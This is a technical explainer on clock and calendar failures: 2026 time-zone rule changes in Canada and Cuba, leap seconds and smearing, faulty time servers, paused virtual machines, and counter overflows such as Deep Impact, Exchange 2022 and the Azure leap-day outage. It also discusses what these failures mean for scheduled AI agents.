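Google began showing calendar users in British Columbia a warning in late October. According to Quintet, the problem also affected events created in the time zones of Alberta, Manitoba and the Northwest Territories, some of which might appear an hour late from 1 November. Google said it would move most of them back automatically, although guests would have to reply to the invitations again. Organisers could move the rest one hour earlier with a button available only in the web version, but guests could not.

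Microsoft added a separate "Pacific Time (British Columbia)" zone to Windows in October, but organisers still had to update existing meetings. In The Canadian Press' *B.C.'s new time zone could cause confusion, from calendars to medical appointments* (2026), Darren Coleman, who runs an IT company in the province, said that existing invitations had the previous time zone "hard-coded into them". Coleman also mentioned door access systems, security cameras and shop tills, since many older systems cannot update themselves.

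Island Health's *November 1 time change*, a notice from Vancouver Island's health authority, told patients to keep the appointment time their clinic had given them by phone, text, email or letter, even if their calendar showed a different one. This rule treats the agreed local time as the real appointment and the calendar entry as a copy that may be wrong.

On 30 October, mySteinbach's *Clocks will not change this weekend* carried a reminder from Manitoba's government, which said that most modern phones and computers would update automatically. That may be true of their clocks, but it does not apply to appointments that a program had already converted to UTC.

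These warnings show that Google and Microsoft expected wrong times and could not correct every event themselves. They all came before 1 November, so they do not show how many people missed appointments. The complaints that *Manitoba staying on daylight time, premier says* (Sanders, 2026) reported on 19 November were about children walking to school in the dark.

### Failures in Cuba

Many phones and computers in Cuba were an hour slow on the morning of 1 November, according to 14ymedio's *Ni los teléfonos obedecen al Gobierno cubano* (2026). Cubadebate's *¿Tu teléfono atrasó la hora este 1 de noviembre?* (2026) explained that most phones had put their clocks back because their time zone data still contained the old rule. One user had to correct all eight devices at home by hand.

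Someone alerted the tz mailing list on 24 October, the day of the announcement. Parenti confirmed two days later that there was an official text, and the maintainers published a new release on 27 October. Google nevertheless said the decision had come too late to update Android before 1 November, and Microsoft planned its Windows correction for later in November.

Google suggested that Cubans correct their phones by choosing another zone that stays four hours behind UTC, such as Puerto Rico's. *ETECSA Offers Guidance Following Time Change Confusion* (Salinas, 2026) reports that the state telephone company, Etecsa, told customers to turn off automatic time and set the clock forward an hour. Both methods display the right time, but Etecsa's leaves the phone using the old offset of −05:00, so it calculates UTC as an hour later than it is. The phone would ring for a 14:00 UTC call at 13:00 UTC.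 An agent on a computer corrected this way would date all its records an hour into the future.

Cuba had done the same thing in 2004, after a problem at a power station. Comments in the tz database, reproduced in ICANN's *Changes in time zone configuration for Cuba*, link to an article in the state newspaper Granma with 30 September in its web address, so the government had given about a month's notice. The database's maintainers didn't hear about the change until 28 October, only days before the clocks would have gone back.

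Other governments have changed their time-zone rules without notice. After such changes in Turkey and Egypt, governments and airlines kept different time from their customers, and people and goods did not arrive when expected, according to a February message on the tz mailing list (2026).

### What to store for a future local time

CalConnect recommended in 2006 that calendars store each event's time zone. The 2026 rule changes are a good test of that advice, and of also storing the expected offset. The table uses the Vancouver appointment.

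| Stored value | After the rules are updated |
|---|---|
| `17:00 UTC` | Appears as 10:00. The entry gives no sign of an error. |
| `09:00, America/Vancouver` | Appears as 09:00 and converts to 16:00 UTC. Timers and copies from before the update stay at 17:00 UTC. |
| `2026-11-10T09:00:00-08:00[America/Vancouver]` | Appears as 09:00 if the program gives local time priority. The old offset reveals that an earlier calculation was different. |

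Winslett recommends a version of the second option for PostgreSQL. The database stores the local time and the zone name, which change only if the user asks. It calculates a UTC time from them for sorting, searching and sending notifications. After each update to the time zone rules, a single command recalculates the UTC times of future appointments. Winslett advises against the extra columns for past events or where the exact instant matters most, such as in log entries and financial transactions.

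The third format comes from RFC 9557, the timestamp standard by Sharma and Bormann. It lets a program look up the offset that current rules give for 09:00 on 10 November in Vancouver and compare it with the offset in the entry. Here the rules give −07:00 and the entry has −08:00, so something has changed since the agent wrote the entry.

The standard does not settle which value should take precedence because, as Winslett notes, it excludes future local times whose zone rules may change. The program therefore needs its own rule. The local time should take precedence for a medical appointment, but the instant should for a rocket launch. A program that makes no choice may fail. JavaScript's Temporal, for example, raises an error by default if the offset and the zone disagree, so an entry that worked for months could start to cause errors on the day of an update.

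The check also depends on having the right zone name. Before Windows had a separate zone for British Columbia, a Vancouver user would normally have chosen the Pacific zone that also covers Seattle. That zone's rules have not changed, so the event's stored offset of −08:00 still matches, the check finds no error, and the appointment stays an hour late. Someone has to correct the zone first, based on the event's location. Abbreviations are worse, because "CST" can mean standard time in Chicago, Cuba or China, and since 2026c the database also uses it for Alberta.

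### Rechecking stored schedules

A program can apply the offset check to all its future entries. Each entry needs a local time, a zone name, the expected offset, the calculated UTC start and the tz release used to calculate it.

```
current = the tz release this program uses

for each future entry e that follows local time:
    if e.release is newer than current:
        report "this machine has old rules"
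        skip to the next entry
    allowed = the offsets e.zone permits at e.local_time
    if e.offset is in allowed:
        e.release = current
        skip to the next entry
    if allowed does not hold exactly one offset:
        ask the user what to do with e
        skip to the next entry
    e.offset    = the one offset in allowed
    e.start_utc = e.local_time - e.offset
    e.release   = current
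    reset the timer for e and report the change
```

The only allowed offset for the Vancouver appointment is −07:00, so the program replaces −08:00 with −07:00 and calculates the start as 09:00 + 7 hours = 16:00 UTC. If that time has already passed, the program should treat the job as a missed run.

The comparison of releases at the top keeps the agent from replacing a correct time with a wrong one. Suppose a calendar service with release 2026b writes an event as 09:00−07:00 in Vancouver, and an agent's container still has an earlier release. The container's rules give −08:00, so without the comparison the agent would find a mismatch and change the event to fit its outdated rules.

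`allowed` has two offsets if the local time falls in a repeated hour and none if it falls in a skipped one. In either case, a stored offset that is not in `allowed` needs a human decision or a rule that the operator has set in advance.

Running this check twice is harmless because the offsets already match on the second run, so nothing changes. Moving every event back an hour is riskier. Google had already moved many events in October, so an agent that subtracted another hour in November would put a 09:00 appointment at 08:00. An agent should therefore read an event again from the calendar service before changing it. If other people have been invited, it should ask its user first, since every change sends the guests a new message.

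The program should run the check at startup and about once a day, in a new process so that it reads the rules from disk. This check does not show whether other components have the new rules. Winslett's quick test for a database is to convert 10:00 on 1 December 2026 in America/Vancouver to UTC, which gives 17:00 with the new rule and 18:00 with the old one. The same test works equally well in the scheduler and the harness.

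### How far the hazard reaches agents

Agents are at risk if they run on local time in a place whose time-zone rules have changed, or if they store future times for people there. The reports from Canada and Cuba do not describe an AI agent acting at the wrong hour, and there seems to be no well-documented case from 2026 that traces a wrong start time to an old container image. The risk to agents is therefore inferred from how the software works, though phones in Cuba did fail in this way.

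Long-running agents are more exposed because the fault can stay hidden for months. An agent that started in March 2026 with the old rules would run its 09:00 Vancouver job on time for almost eight months. From 1 November it would start the job at 10:00 every day until 14 March 2027, when the old rules put clocks forward and the job is on time again. An operator who looks only at the logs may not notice, because the container uses the same old rules for its timestamps and records each late run as "09:00".

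An hour's delay is a nuisance for a morning briefing, but it can matter a great deal for an agent that submits bids before a deadline or reminds patients to stop eating before surgery. Operators can remove most of this risk by rebuilding images and restarting agents every few weeks, since the tz database went from release 2026b to 2026f between April and the start of December. That may still be too slow when notice is as short as Cuba's, so an agent that serves people there needs a way to receive urgent updates.

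Notes in plain text are harder to correct. If an agent wrote "appointment at 17:00 UTC on 10 November" in its notes in February, neither a new tz release nor the check above will change that sentence, and the model may also have learned the old rule in training. Notes that name the calendar entry are safer, because the agent can then look up the appointment's current time whenever it needs it.

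## Leap seconds, corrected clocks and suspended machines

A new time-zone rule changes how a program converts an instant to local time but does not affect the computer's count of seconds. Other failures start in the count itself, when a clock repeats a second, jumps to the wrong year or stops while the machine sleeps. Leap seconds are the best-studied cause of these failures.

### Why UTC needed an extra second

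A day usually lasts slightly more than 86,400 atomic seconds. *Leap second*, an archived encyclopedia article, puts the excess at roughly a thousandth of a second, which adds up to a whole second in about three years. From 1972, timekeepers kept UTC within 0.9 seconds of UT1, the time measured by the Earth's rotation. When the gap approached that limit, the International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service (IERS) announced a leap second.

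The rule mainly served navigators. Dimarcq and Tavella (2025) explain in *Report from the CCTF*, a presentation to the directors of national measurement institutes, that people navigating by the sky in the 1970s used UTC to approximate the Earth's angle of rotation. An error of one second could put them up to 400 metres off at the equator. The IERS now publishes the angle far more precisely, and most satellite navigation systems run on time scales without leap seconds.

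Unix time ignores leap seconds, so Linux had no number for the one added at the end of 2016 and used the previous second's number twice.

| UTC | Unix time on Linux |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:58 | 1,483,228,798 |
| 23:59:59 | 1,483,228,799 |
| 23:59:60 | 1,483,228,799 |
| 1 January 2017, 00:00:00 | 1,483,228,800 |

APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* describes a conflict between two goals of Unix time. Unix time is meant to count steady seconds, so that programs can measure durations, and to agree with the UTC calendar. It can't do both on a day with an extra second.

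### Linux servers in June 2012

The leap second at the end of 30 June 2012 triggered a fault in Linux that took down Reddit, LinkedIn and the booking system of the airline Qantas. An analyst recalls the outages in Schuman (2026), *Leap second proposal will keep software stacks in sync*.

A program with nothing to do can ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to wake it at a certain wall-clock time. To handle these requests, the kernel's timer code stored the difference between the wall clock and the monotonic clock, which the kernel updated whenever someone set the wall clock. For the leap second, however, the kernel set the wall clock back by a second without updating the stored difference, so the timers ran one second ahead of the wall clock.

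1. The wall clock reads 00:00:10.0, but the timer code calculates 00:00:11.0.
2. A program asks to sleep until 00:00:10.1, a tenth of a second away.
3. According to the timer code, that moment passed 0.9 seconds ago. The kernel wakes the program immediately and reports that the wait has timed out.
4. The program finds no work to do and asks for another tenth of a second.

The program should have repeated this loop ten times a second, but it ran as fast as the processor allowed. Longer waits ended only one second early, which few people would notice. Databases and Java programs use many short waits, so on some servers several programs were spinning at once. They kept spinning until someone restarted the machine or set its clock. Setting the clock to the time it already showed was enough, because that made the kernel update the stored difference.

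The kernel did insert the extra second and left out only one update, so *Why Synchronized Time is a Fiction* (2026) is a little too broad in blaming kernel code that was not designed for a 61-second minute. This was the 25th leap second, although the analyst quoted by Schuman says nobody had tested for the problem because it had never happened before. The previous leap second had been at the end of 2008, and events this rare give developers few chances to find a mistake in normal use.

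A similar loop in an agent's harness could be expensive. If the harness calls the model each time a wait ends, timers that return immediately could cause thousands of paid calls in a few minutes. Capping calls per minute would limit the damage whatever caused the loop.

### Cloudflare on 1 January 2017

Cloudflare answers DNS queries, the requests that turn a website's name into a numerical address. In *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, Graham-Cumming traces the company's DNS failure to "the belief that time cannot go backwards".

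Some customers' website names pointed to another name instead of an address, so Cloudflare's software had to ask one of several internal servers for the address. It timed each answer by subtracting one wall-clock reading from another, then used a smoothed average for each server to favour the fastest.

The servers normally answered within a few milliseconds. If the clock went back a second during a query, a 5-millisecond answer appeared to take −995 milliseconds. If each new measurement counted for, say, one part in 500 of the average, three such answers would take an average of 5 milliseconds to about 3, then 1, then −1. The software later passed the negative average to a random-number function, which stops with an error if its input is negative. Other code caught the error, so the server stayed up, but the customer's query failed.

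The failure affected about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare at its peak, and fewer than 1% of web requests resulted in an error. Only queries in progress at midnight could produce a negative measurement, which probably explains why few machines had the problem.

Cloudflare's engineers confirmed the cause by 00:34 UTC and had patched the worst-affected machines within 90 minutes. The patch, a one-character change, made the software discard a server's average and start measuring again if time had gone backwards. The engineers also restarted the software everywhere. The last errors ended at 06:45, nearly seven hours after the one-second clock fault, because the software had stored the bad result and kept using it.

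Burke points out that code can fail in a similar way if it receives a negative time limit and stops with an error.

### Two readings in one timestamp

Cloudflare's program was written in Go, which at the time gave programmers only the wall clock. The failure led to changes in Go's standard library, according to a message in the mailing list thread *What's "right"?*. Since version 1.9, released in August 2017, Go has returned both a wall-clock reading and a monotonic reading when a program requests the current time. If the program subtracts one such time from another, Go uses the monotonic readings.

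Astier (2017) noted that the change added no new functions. Existing code, including the kind of subtraction that had failed at Cloudflare, became correct when its owners rebuilt it with the new version. This mattered because Cox had found many programs measuring durations with the wall clock, and few of their owners would have corrected them by hand.

When a program saves a time to a file or sends it to another machine, Go keeps only the wall-clock part, so the protection ends. An agent that reads "last run at 09:00" from its notes is therefore relying on the wall clock again.

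### Spreading the second over a day

Google avoided the repeated second with a leap smear, which spreads the extra second over 24 hours by running the clocks slightly slow, so they never go backwards. *Why Synchronized Time is a Fiction* reports that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft adopted similar methods. The smear slows clocks by about 11.6 parts per million, so an hour lasts 42 milliseconds too long and a ten-minute timer fires 7 milliseconds late. The quartz clocks in ordinary computers can drift by more than this, so the smear causes no problems for most software.

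Smeared time differs from UTC while the smear lasts. If the smear runs from noon to noon around a leap second at midnight, the smeared clock gradually falls behind UTC, reaching half a second behind just before the leap second. The extra second in UTC then puts the smeared clock half a second ahead, and the gap closes by the following noon.

Mixing the two kinds of clock can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a server on UTC sends a request at 23:59:50.000, shortly before the leap second, and the request takes 20 milliseconds to reach a server on smeared time. The second server records its arrival at 23:59:49.520. When the logs are sorted by time, the request appears to arrive before it was sent, and a program that calculates its age gets −480 milliseconds.

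If a computer takes its time from both kinds of server, its sources can be up to half a second apart, and its clock may jump by that amount when it switches from one to the other. The standard program for NTP, the Network Time Protocol that most computers use to set their clocks, makes a sudden correction when an error stays above 128 milliseconds. Clocks also differed between companies that smeared over different periods, which made a leap second harder to manage for a business that used several suppliers. Schuman quotes the technology executive Boris Kolev on the risk that a company's cloud provider, database and login system all "interpret the same moment differently".

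### The decision of October 2026

On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the treaty body that governs the metric system, voted to make UTC continuous from 20 May 2027. The permitted difference between UTC and Earth-rotation time will rise from 0.9 seconds to 3,600, 罗 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*. Patrizia Tavella of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), cited by 荆 (2026) in *投票在即 闰秒或将被取消？*, says a gap of one hour would take more than 3,000 years to build up. Leap seconds are therefore over in practice, though a "leap hour" may one day be needed.

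The Conference had decided in 2022 to raise the limit by 2035. BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting*, the minutes of a March 2026 committee meeting, explains that timekeepers brought the date forward because the Earth had started turning faster. Under the old rule they might have had to remove a second, so that clocks went from 23:59:58 straight to 00:00:00. All 27 leap seconds since 1972 added a second, so no one has tried a negative one on working systems.

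Experts at a workshop in March 2025 put the chance of a negative leap second before 2035 at 25–30%, according to Dimarcq and Tavella, and thought an ordinary, positive leap second slightly more likely. The proposal to the Conference used 30% by 2035. *Lunar nutation effect defines the sign of the Earth rotation rate* (2026) disputes the urgency. It attributes much of the recent speeding-up of the Earth's rotation to an 18.6-year cycle in the Moon's orbit, which has tended to slow the rotation since 2022. By its account, there is no immediate threat of a negative leap second before the cycle's next minimum, around 2040, but it expects a more reliable forecast to be possible only in early 2028.

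Most industries that the timekeepers consulted regarded even a small chance of a negative leap second as a high risk, because leap seconds come with only six months' notice and comprehensive tests are impossible. The case for acting early therefore did not depend on the 30% estimate being right. BIPM's *Latest Updates from 2025 CCTF Meeting* (2025) lists fears that systems might apply the change wrongly, ignore it or crash. Dimarcq and Tavella reported that preventive work would cost hundreds of billions. They also noted a danger to UTC itself, since users who feared a negative leap second might switch to GPS time.

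Without leap seconds, astronomers and others who need the Earth's exact angle can no longer use UTC as an approximation and will have to look up the difference. *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes one astronomer who welcomes the change because a uniform time scale makes many events easier to predict. For everyone else, the drift is tiny compared with the hour that many countries add every spring.

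Another leap second before 20 May 2027 is almost impossible. The IERS's *Bulletin C number 72*, which Parenti (2026) forwarded to the tz mailing list in July, rules out a leap second at the end of December 2026 and gives the ends of June and December as the possible dates. The next possible date, 30 June 2027, falls after the new rule takes effect. An older IERS explanation describes June and December only as the first preference, so another date was not strictly forbidden. But the IERS website listed no leap second as scheduled, and on 8 September UTC and Earth-rotation time differed by less than a thousandth of a second.

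### Wrong time from a trusted server

A leap second moved the clock by only one second. Other clock steps can be far larger.

On 19 November 2012, two time servers at the US Naval Observatory, which keeps official time for the American military, reported the year as 2000 for nearly an hour. Some company networks set their clocks back twelve years, and their users could not log in. Login systems often reject any request whose timestamp is more than five minutes off.

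A similar fault hit the Australian telephone company Telstra on 8 July 2026. Telstra ran three time servers for its mobile network, in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth (Hochstein, 2026, *Thoughts on the July 8th Telestra outage report*). A wrong date from the Melbourne server spread through the core of the network (Telecompaper, *Telstra outage exposed years of weaknesses in network timing, audit finds*). The outage disrupted calls, mobile data, payment terminals and transport (Telecompaper, *Telstra blames software defect for nationwide mobile outage*). Telstra noticed the problem at about 4:30 a.m. and had fixed it by 4 p.m. The server's manufacturer had warned months earlier of a date rollover in the device.

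A computer can protect itself by comparing several time servers. It needs at least three independent ones to identify a single wrong server, because with one it cannot detect an error and with two it cannot tell which is wrong. The two Naval Observatory servers both gave the year 2000, so a computer that used them and one other server would have found a majority for that year.

Refusing large corrections also helps. The standard NTP program shuts down if the error exceeds 1,000 seconds, which leaves the computer's clock still nearly right. However, administrators commonly allow one correction of any size at startup, in case the machine's clock has lost the date, so a machine that restarts during the bad hour will accept the wrong year.

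Secure Time Seeding, a Windows feature, can make the clock jump by a large amount even when no time server is faulty. It estimates the time from the first message a server sends in an encrypted connection, which used to include the server's clock reading. Many servers now fill that field with random bytes. Windows compares several connections to filter out bad values, but the filter can fail. In a case that became public in 2023, the clock jumped 55 days ahead on a server in Norway that tracked which company handled each phone number. Administrators can turn the feature off.

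Suppose such a jump happens on a machine that runs one agent every morning and another that sends invoices on the first of each month. At least one first of the month falls within the 55 days. A scheduler that runs missed jobs late will start both agents immediately, so customers receive next month's invoices early. Debian's cron, with its three-hour rule, would skip the jobs scheduled in between.

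Correcting the clock can cause further problems. If the scheduler saved a "last run" time that is now almost two months in the future, and calculates the next run from it, the morning report will stop until then. There may be no error message, because nothing has crashed. Setting the clock forward can also end a lease, a temporary claim on a shared resource, while its holder is still working.

A wrong clock can also cut an agent off from its model, because most agents reach their model over the internet and encrypted connections rely on certificates with a start date and an end date. If the clock shows the year 2000, almost every certificate appears to start in the future, and an agent that checks them properly can't contact its model, its mail service or anything else. That failure is easy to notice. A clock 55 days fast can cause a failure that is harder to notice, because it may make only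 some certificates look expired, and the agent could lose a few of its tools and carry on with the rest.

### Restored virtual machines

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and most cloud servers are virtual machines. The physical machine that runs a virtual machine, called the host, can pause it, save its memory and disk, and resume it later, perhaps on different hardware. The programs inside receive no signal that time has passed. When the virtual machine resumes, its wall clock typically continues from the time of the pause, then jumps forwards when a time server or the host corrects it.

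Restoring an old copy causes a harder problem. Suppose an operator saves a copy of an agent's machine on Tuesday evening and restores it on Friday after a fault. The clock is soon correct, but the scheduler's records end on Tuesday, so it may treat Wednesday's and Thursday's jobs as missed and run them again. The agent's notes also end on Tuesday, so they don't show that it has already answered Wednesday's mail. Because a correct clock doesn't prevent this, the agent has to check outside services, such as the sent mail folder, before it repeats any work.

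Starting two machines from the same copy creates a related risk. Both have the same schedule and notes, so both will do the 09:00 job unless something coordinates them.

### A 60-minute timer and a two-hour sleep

Suppose a program sets a 60-minute timer at 10:00, and the machine stops at 10:20 for two hours. When the timer goes off depends on which clock it uses and on whether the machine is a sleeping laptop or a virtual machine that its host has paused.

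| Timer's clock | Laptop asleep from 10:20 to 12:20 | Virtual machine paused from 10:20 to 12:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wall clock | Fires at 12:20, on waking | Fires once something corrects the clock, or at 13:00 if nothing does |
| CLOCK_MONOTONIC | Fires at 13:00 | Fires at 13:00 |
| CLOCK_BOOTTIME | Fires at 12:20, on waking | Usually fires at 13:00 |

When the laptop wakes, its wall clock reads 12:20, which is past the 11:00 deadline, so a timer set on that clock fires immediately. A CLOCK_MONOTONIC timer counted 20 minutes before the sleep and still has 40 left. CLOCK_BOOTTIME includes the sleep, so it has counted 140 minutes and its timer also fires immediately. In the virtual machine, all three clocks usually stop during the pause, because the guest operating system is not running and did not put itself to sleep.

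None of these timers fires at 11:00. Linux has alarm clocks that can wake a sleeping laptop when a timer is due, but a program needs extra permission to use them, and they cannot resume a virtual machine that the host has paused.

The best clock depends on the purpose of the 60 minutes. If they limit how long an agent may work on a task, CLOCK_MONOTONIC is right, because the agent worked for only 20 minutes before the laptop slept. A wall-clock limit would stop the agent when the laptop woke, with 40 minutes unused.

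If the 60 minutes are the life of a login token issued at 10:00, CLOCK_MONOTONIC is the wrong clock to use. The service will refuse the token from 11:00 onwards, but at 12:20 the agent's timer still has 40 minutes left, so the agent tries to use the token and gets an error. CLOCK_BOOTTIME handles this case correctly on a laptop, but usually not in a paused virtual machine. The safest approach is to treat a refused token as a normal event, request a new one, and check whether the interrupted action took effect before retrying it.

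### Laptops and cloud machines

Suspension will affect agents on laptops far more often than any other clock problem. Many laptops sleep every night and between meetings, so an agent that runs for a month may go through dozens of sleeps. Anthropic's local scheduled tasks start only while the computer is awake, which makes missed runs routine for its users. An agent may also wake halfway through a task with closed network connections and an outdated time in its context. Large clock steps are probably rare on laptops, though a long sleep or a flat battery can leave the clock wrong until the machine reaches a time server.

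Cloud servers rarely sleep the way laptops do, but a provider may pause an agent's virtual machine to save money while the agent waits for a reply. If this happens every time the agent is idle, a cloud agent could be interrupted as often as one on a laptop, and CLOCK_BOOTTIME will not reveal these pauses. The harness can get the time from an outside service whenever it resumes.

A wrong time server is a smaller risk for any one agent, but it can affect every machine in a company at once, including the backups. Telstra's outage involved telephone equipment. There is no comparable public account of AI agents acting on a wrong date, so the effect on agents is an inference from how schedulers and certificates work.

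A harness on a laptop can tell sleep from a clock step by recording the wall clock, CLOCK_BOOTTIME and CLOCK_MONOTONIC about once a minute. If the wall clock and CLOCK_BOOTTIME have both advanced by 121 minutes and CLOCK_MONOTONIC by one, the machine slept for two hours. If the wall clock has advanced by 55 days and the other two by one minute, the date was changed, and the harness should check it against an independent source before starting any overdue jobs.

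## Date rollovers and counters that run out

A correct clock can still cause a failure if the software that reads it has no room for the number or gets the calendar wrong. A value can outgrow its field, the fixed amount of space that a program sets aside for it. The year 2000 problem happened this way, because many programs stored only two digits of the year. A program can also assume that every year has 365 days or that every month has a 31st, and then produce a date that does not exist or get stuck in a calculation that never ends.

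### How long a counter lasts

A field of *n* bits can hold 2^n values, so a 32-bit counter that starts at zero can reach 4,294,967,295. A signed field, which can also hold negative numbers, has a maximum about half as large, 2,147,483,647 (2^31 − 1). The time a counter lasts is the number of values multiplied by the unit it counts, so a 32-bit counter may last less than a month or most of a lifetime.

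| Values available | Unit | Runs out after | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^31 | Millisecond | 24.9 days | Timers in Node.js |
| 2^31 | Hundredth of a second | 248.6 days | Boeing 787 generators (probably) |
| 2^32 | Tenth of a second | 13.6 years | Deep Impact (probably) |
| 2^10 | Week | 19.6 years | GPS dates |
| 2^31 | Second | 68 years | Unix time in 32 bits |

When a counter's next value doesn't fit, the counter may wrap around to its lowest value, or the program may stop with an error or substitute another number without reporting it.

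### Deep Impact, August 2013

NASA launched the Deep Impact probe in January 2005 to fire a copper projectile into a comet, which it did within six months. NASA kept using the probe for another eight years, and engineers last heard from it on 8 August 2013. The mission's chief scientist, Michael A'Hearn, said that running so far past the design lifetime had caused the on-board time to overflow, which made the computer reboot continuously (Clark, 2013, *NASA declares end to Deep Impact comet mission*). The probe then probably lost its orientation, turned its solar panels away from the Sun and drained its batteries.

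*NASA Declares End to Deep Impact Comet Mission* (Vergano, 2013) reports that Deep Impact's fault-protection software would have misread any date after 11 August 2013. That date fits a 32-bit count of tenths of a second since the start of 2000, which would run out after 429,496,729.6 seconds (4,971 days and 39 minutes), just after midnight on 11 August 2013.

Outside readers inferred the rollover from the date, but NASA did not confirm it. *The Deep Impact Mission is officially over* (Lakdawalla, 2013) quotes NASA as saying that the exact cause is unknown and that analysis had found a potential problem with "computer time tagging". The last contact came three days before the supposed rollover, so nobody observed the failure. Still, a match to the day with such an ordinary counter is unlikely to be a coincidence.

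A counter that lasted until 2013 must have seemed more than enough for a mission due to end in 2005. The software that failed was meant to protect the spacecraft, and it responded by rebooting, which could not help because a reboot did not change the date.

### Microsoft Exchange, 1 January 2022

On New Year's Day 2022, Exchange servers that companies ran themselves stopped delivering email. Exchange scans messages for malware using signature files, which describe known threats, and Microsoft numbered these files by date. The first one of 2022 was 2201010001, apparently year 22, month 01, day 01 and serial number 0001. Commercial Integrator (2022) reported that the scanner tried to store this number in a signed 32-bit field, whose maximum it exceeded by more than 53 million.

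The highest possible number for 2021, 2112319999, still fit, so the numbering worked through 31 December 2021 and could not work after that. If Microsoft had written the year in full and shortened the serial number, as in 2022010101, the format would have lasted through 2147.

Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022) explains that the version check crashed the scanner, so unscanned messages waited in the queue. Until a fix was ready, administrators could get mail moving again by switching off malware scanning on every server and restarting the mail service, as *The FIP-FS Scan Process failed initialisation* (Wesselius, 2022) advised. Many therefore had to choose between no mail and unscanned mail during a holiday. Setting the server's clock back would probably not have helped, because the version number came from a file, not the clock.

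Agents and their harnesses also often build labels from dates, for invoices or for their own runs. A label in Exchange's format would now be too big for a signed 32-bit field, so anyone who tried it would find out on the first day. Exchange's labels fit at first, so its developers got no such early warning.

### The GPS week, April 2019

GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number and a count of seconds within the week. The original signal gives the week number ten bits, so it runs from 0 to 1,023 and starts again. The count began on 6 January 1980 and returned to zero on 22 August 1999 and 7 April 2019. A receiver has to work out which 1,024-week period it is in, and one that picks the previous period gives a date 7,168 days too early, such as 22 August 1999 instead of 7 April 2019. New York City's own wireless network, which traffic lights and police licence-plate readers used, broke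 down on the weekend of the 2019 reset.

The next reset is on 21 November 2038, but some equipment will fail before then. Manufacturers often write a base date into a receiver's software, and the receiver assumes that every week number falls in the 1,024 weeks that start on that date. This moves the rollover to a date specific to the device, which may be why Telstra's time server failed on a Wednesday when no reset was due.

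Few agents read GPS signals themselves. They are more likely to get a wrong date from a time server that does.

### The Boeing 787 and 248 days of power

The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), found that after a Boeing 787 airliner had been powered continuously for 248 days, all its generator control units could enter a protective "failsafe mode" at the same moment because of a software counter in each unit. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating current, and the crew might lose control. The FAA's summary does not give the counter's unit of time, but 2^31 hundredths of a second is 248.55 days, which is a close match.

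Having several generators would not have protected against this failure, because units powered up at the same time would reach the limit together. Boeing found the problem in laboratory tests, not in flight, according to HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*.

The FAA first ordered airlines to switch the aircraft's power off at regular intervals, which reset the counters and prevented the fault for another 248 days each time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that order with a requirement to install new software.

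### The year 2038

Unix time in a signed 32-bit field reaches its largest value at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. A second later the field typically wraps to −2,147,483,648, which a program would read as 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901. Modern operating systems mostly use 64 bits, which postpones the problem for billions of years. Small devices, file formats and some databases still use the 32-bit format.

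Programs that store future dates reach the limit early. Suppose an agent records a twelve-year loan that starts in December 2026 and writes the final payment date, in December 2038, into an old 32-bit column. The entry fails or turns into a date in the early 1900s, eleven years before the current date reaches the limit.

### The Zune's endless year

On 31 December 2008, many of Microsoft's Zune music players froze during startup. Their clock chip counted days from the start of 1980, and the player's software converted this count to a year by subtracting one year at a time, in outline as follows.

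```
year = 1980
while days > 365:
    if year is a leap year:
        if days > 366:
            days = days - 366
            year = year + 1
    else:
        days = days - 365
        year = year + 1
```

On that date the count was 10,593 days. Subtracting the 10,227 days from 1980 through 2007 leaves 366. The loop continues because 366 is more than 365, but in a leap year such as 2008 the program subtracts days only if the count is more than 366. It therefore subtracts nothing, and the next pass begins with the same numbers. The player stayed stuck in this loop, much as a scheduler can get stuck searching for 02:30 on the day clocks go forward.

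The count rose to 10,594 on 1 January, the loop ended normally, and the players worked again after a restart. The bug appears only on the 366th day of a leap year. The Zune went on sale in late 2006, so 31 December 2008 was the first such day after its release.

### Azure, 29 February 2012

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had a much larger failure on the leap day of 2012, which Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) describes almost hour by hour. Each virtual machine contained a helper program, which Microsoft calls the guest agent, although it had nothing to do with AI. When a virtual machine started, the helper created a certificate so that the physical server could send it encrypted passwords and keys. The certificate was valid for a year, and the helper calculated its last day by adding one to the year in the current date.

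From midnight UTC on 29 February 2012, adding one year to the current date gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist. The attempt to create a certificate therefore failed, and the helper shut down without reporting an error. Azure's automatic recovery, which worked as designed, caused what followed.

1. The physical server waited 25 minutes to hear from the helper, then restarted the virtual machine. The helper failed again for the same reason.
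2. After three failures, 75 minutes in all, the server reported itself as broken. The designers had assumed that a software fault would produce an error message, so silence had to mean bad hardware.
3. The program in charge of the cluster, a group of about 1,000 servers, took that server out of service and moved its virtual machines to healthy ones.
4. A moved virtual machine starts afresh, so it needed a new certificate. It failed on the new server as well, and 75 minutes later that server looked broken too.

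Each cluster had a limit on how many servers could go out of service in this way. Once it reached the limit, the cluster stopped moving virtual machines and installing updates until a person intervened. Many clusters were already rolling out new software, so they hit the bug immediately and reached the limit at 01:15 UTC, which stopped the cascade in those clusters before anyone knew the cause.

Engineers responded to the alarms and identified the bug at 02:38. At 02:55 they disabled service management in every cluster worldwide, a step Microsoft had never taken before. This prevented customers from starting, stopping or changing applications, but it also kept them from making the outage worse by starting virtual machines that were bound to fail. Most applications that ran on several virtual machines stayed up with somewhat less capacity.

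The engineers had corrected code ready at 07:20 and, after testing it, began sending it to all clusters at 10:11. By 13:23 most clusters had service management again. Seven clusters fared much worse because the bug had hit them at the start of the software rollout. For these, the engineers combined an older version of the server software with the corrected helper and tested it on one server. The virtual machines started, but the engineers did not check whether they could reach the network. At 10:47 they installed the package, which contained a mismatched networking component, on every server in the seven clusters at once. Every virtual machine there lost its connection, including those that had been healthy. This also affected users of other Azure services that ran in those clusters. The clusters were largely working by 16:00, but Microsoft did not report all services healthy until 10:15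 on 1 March.

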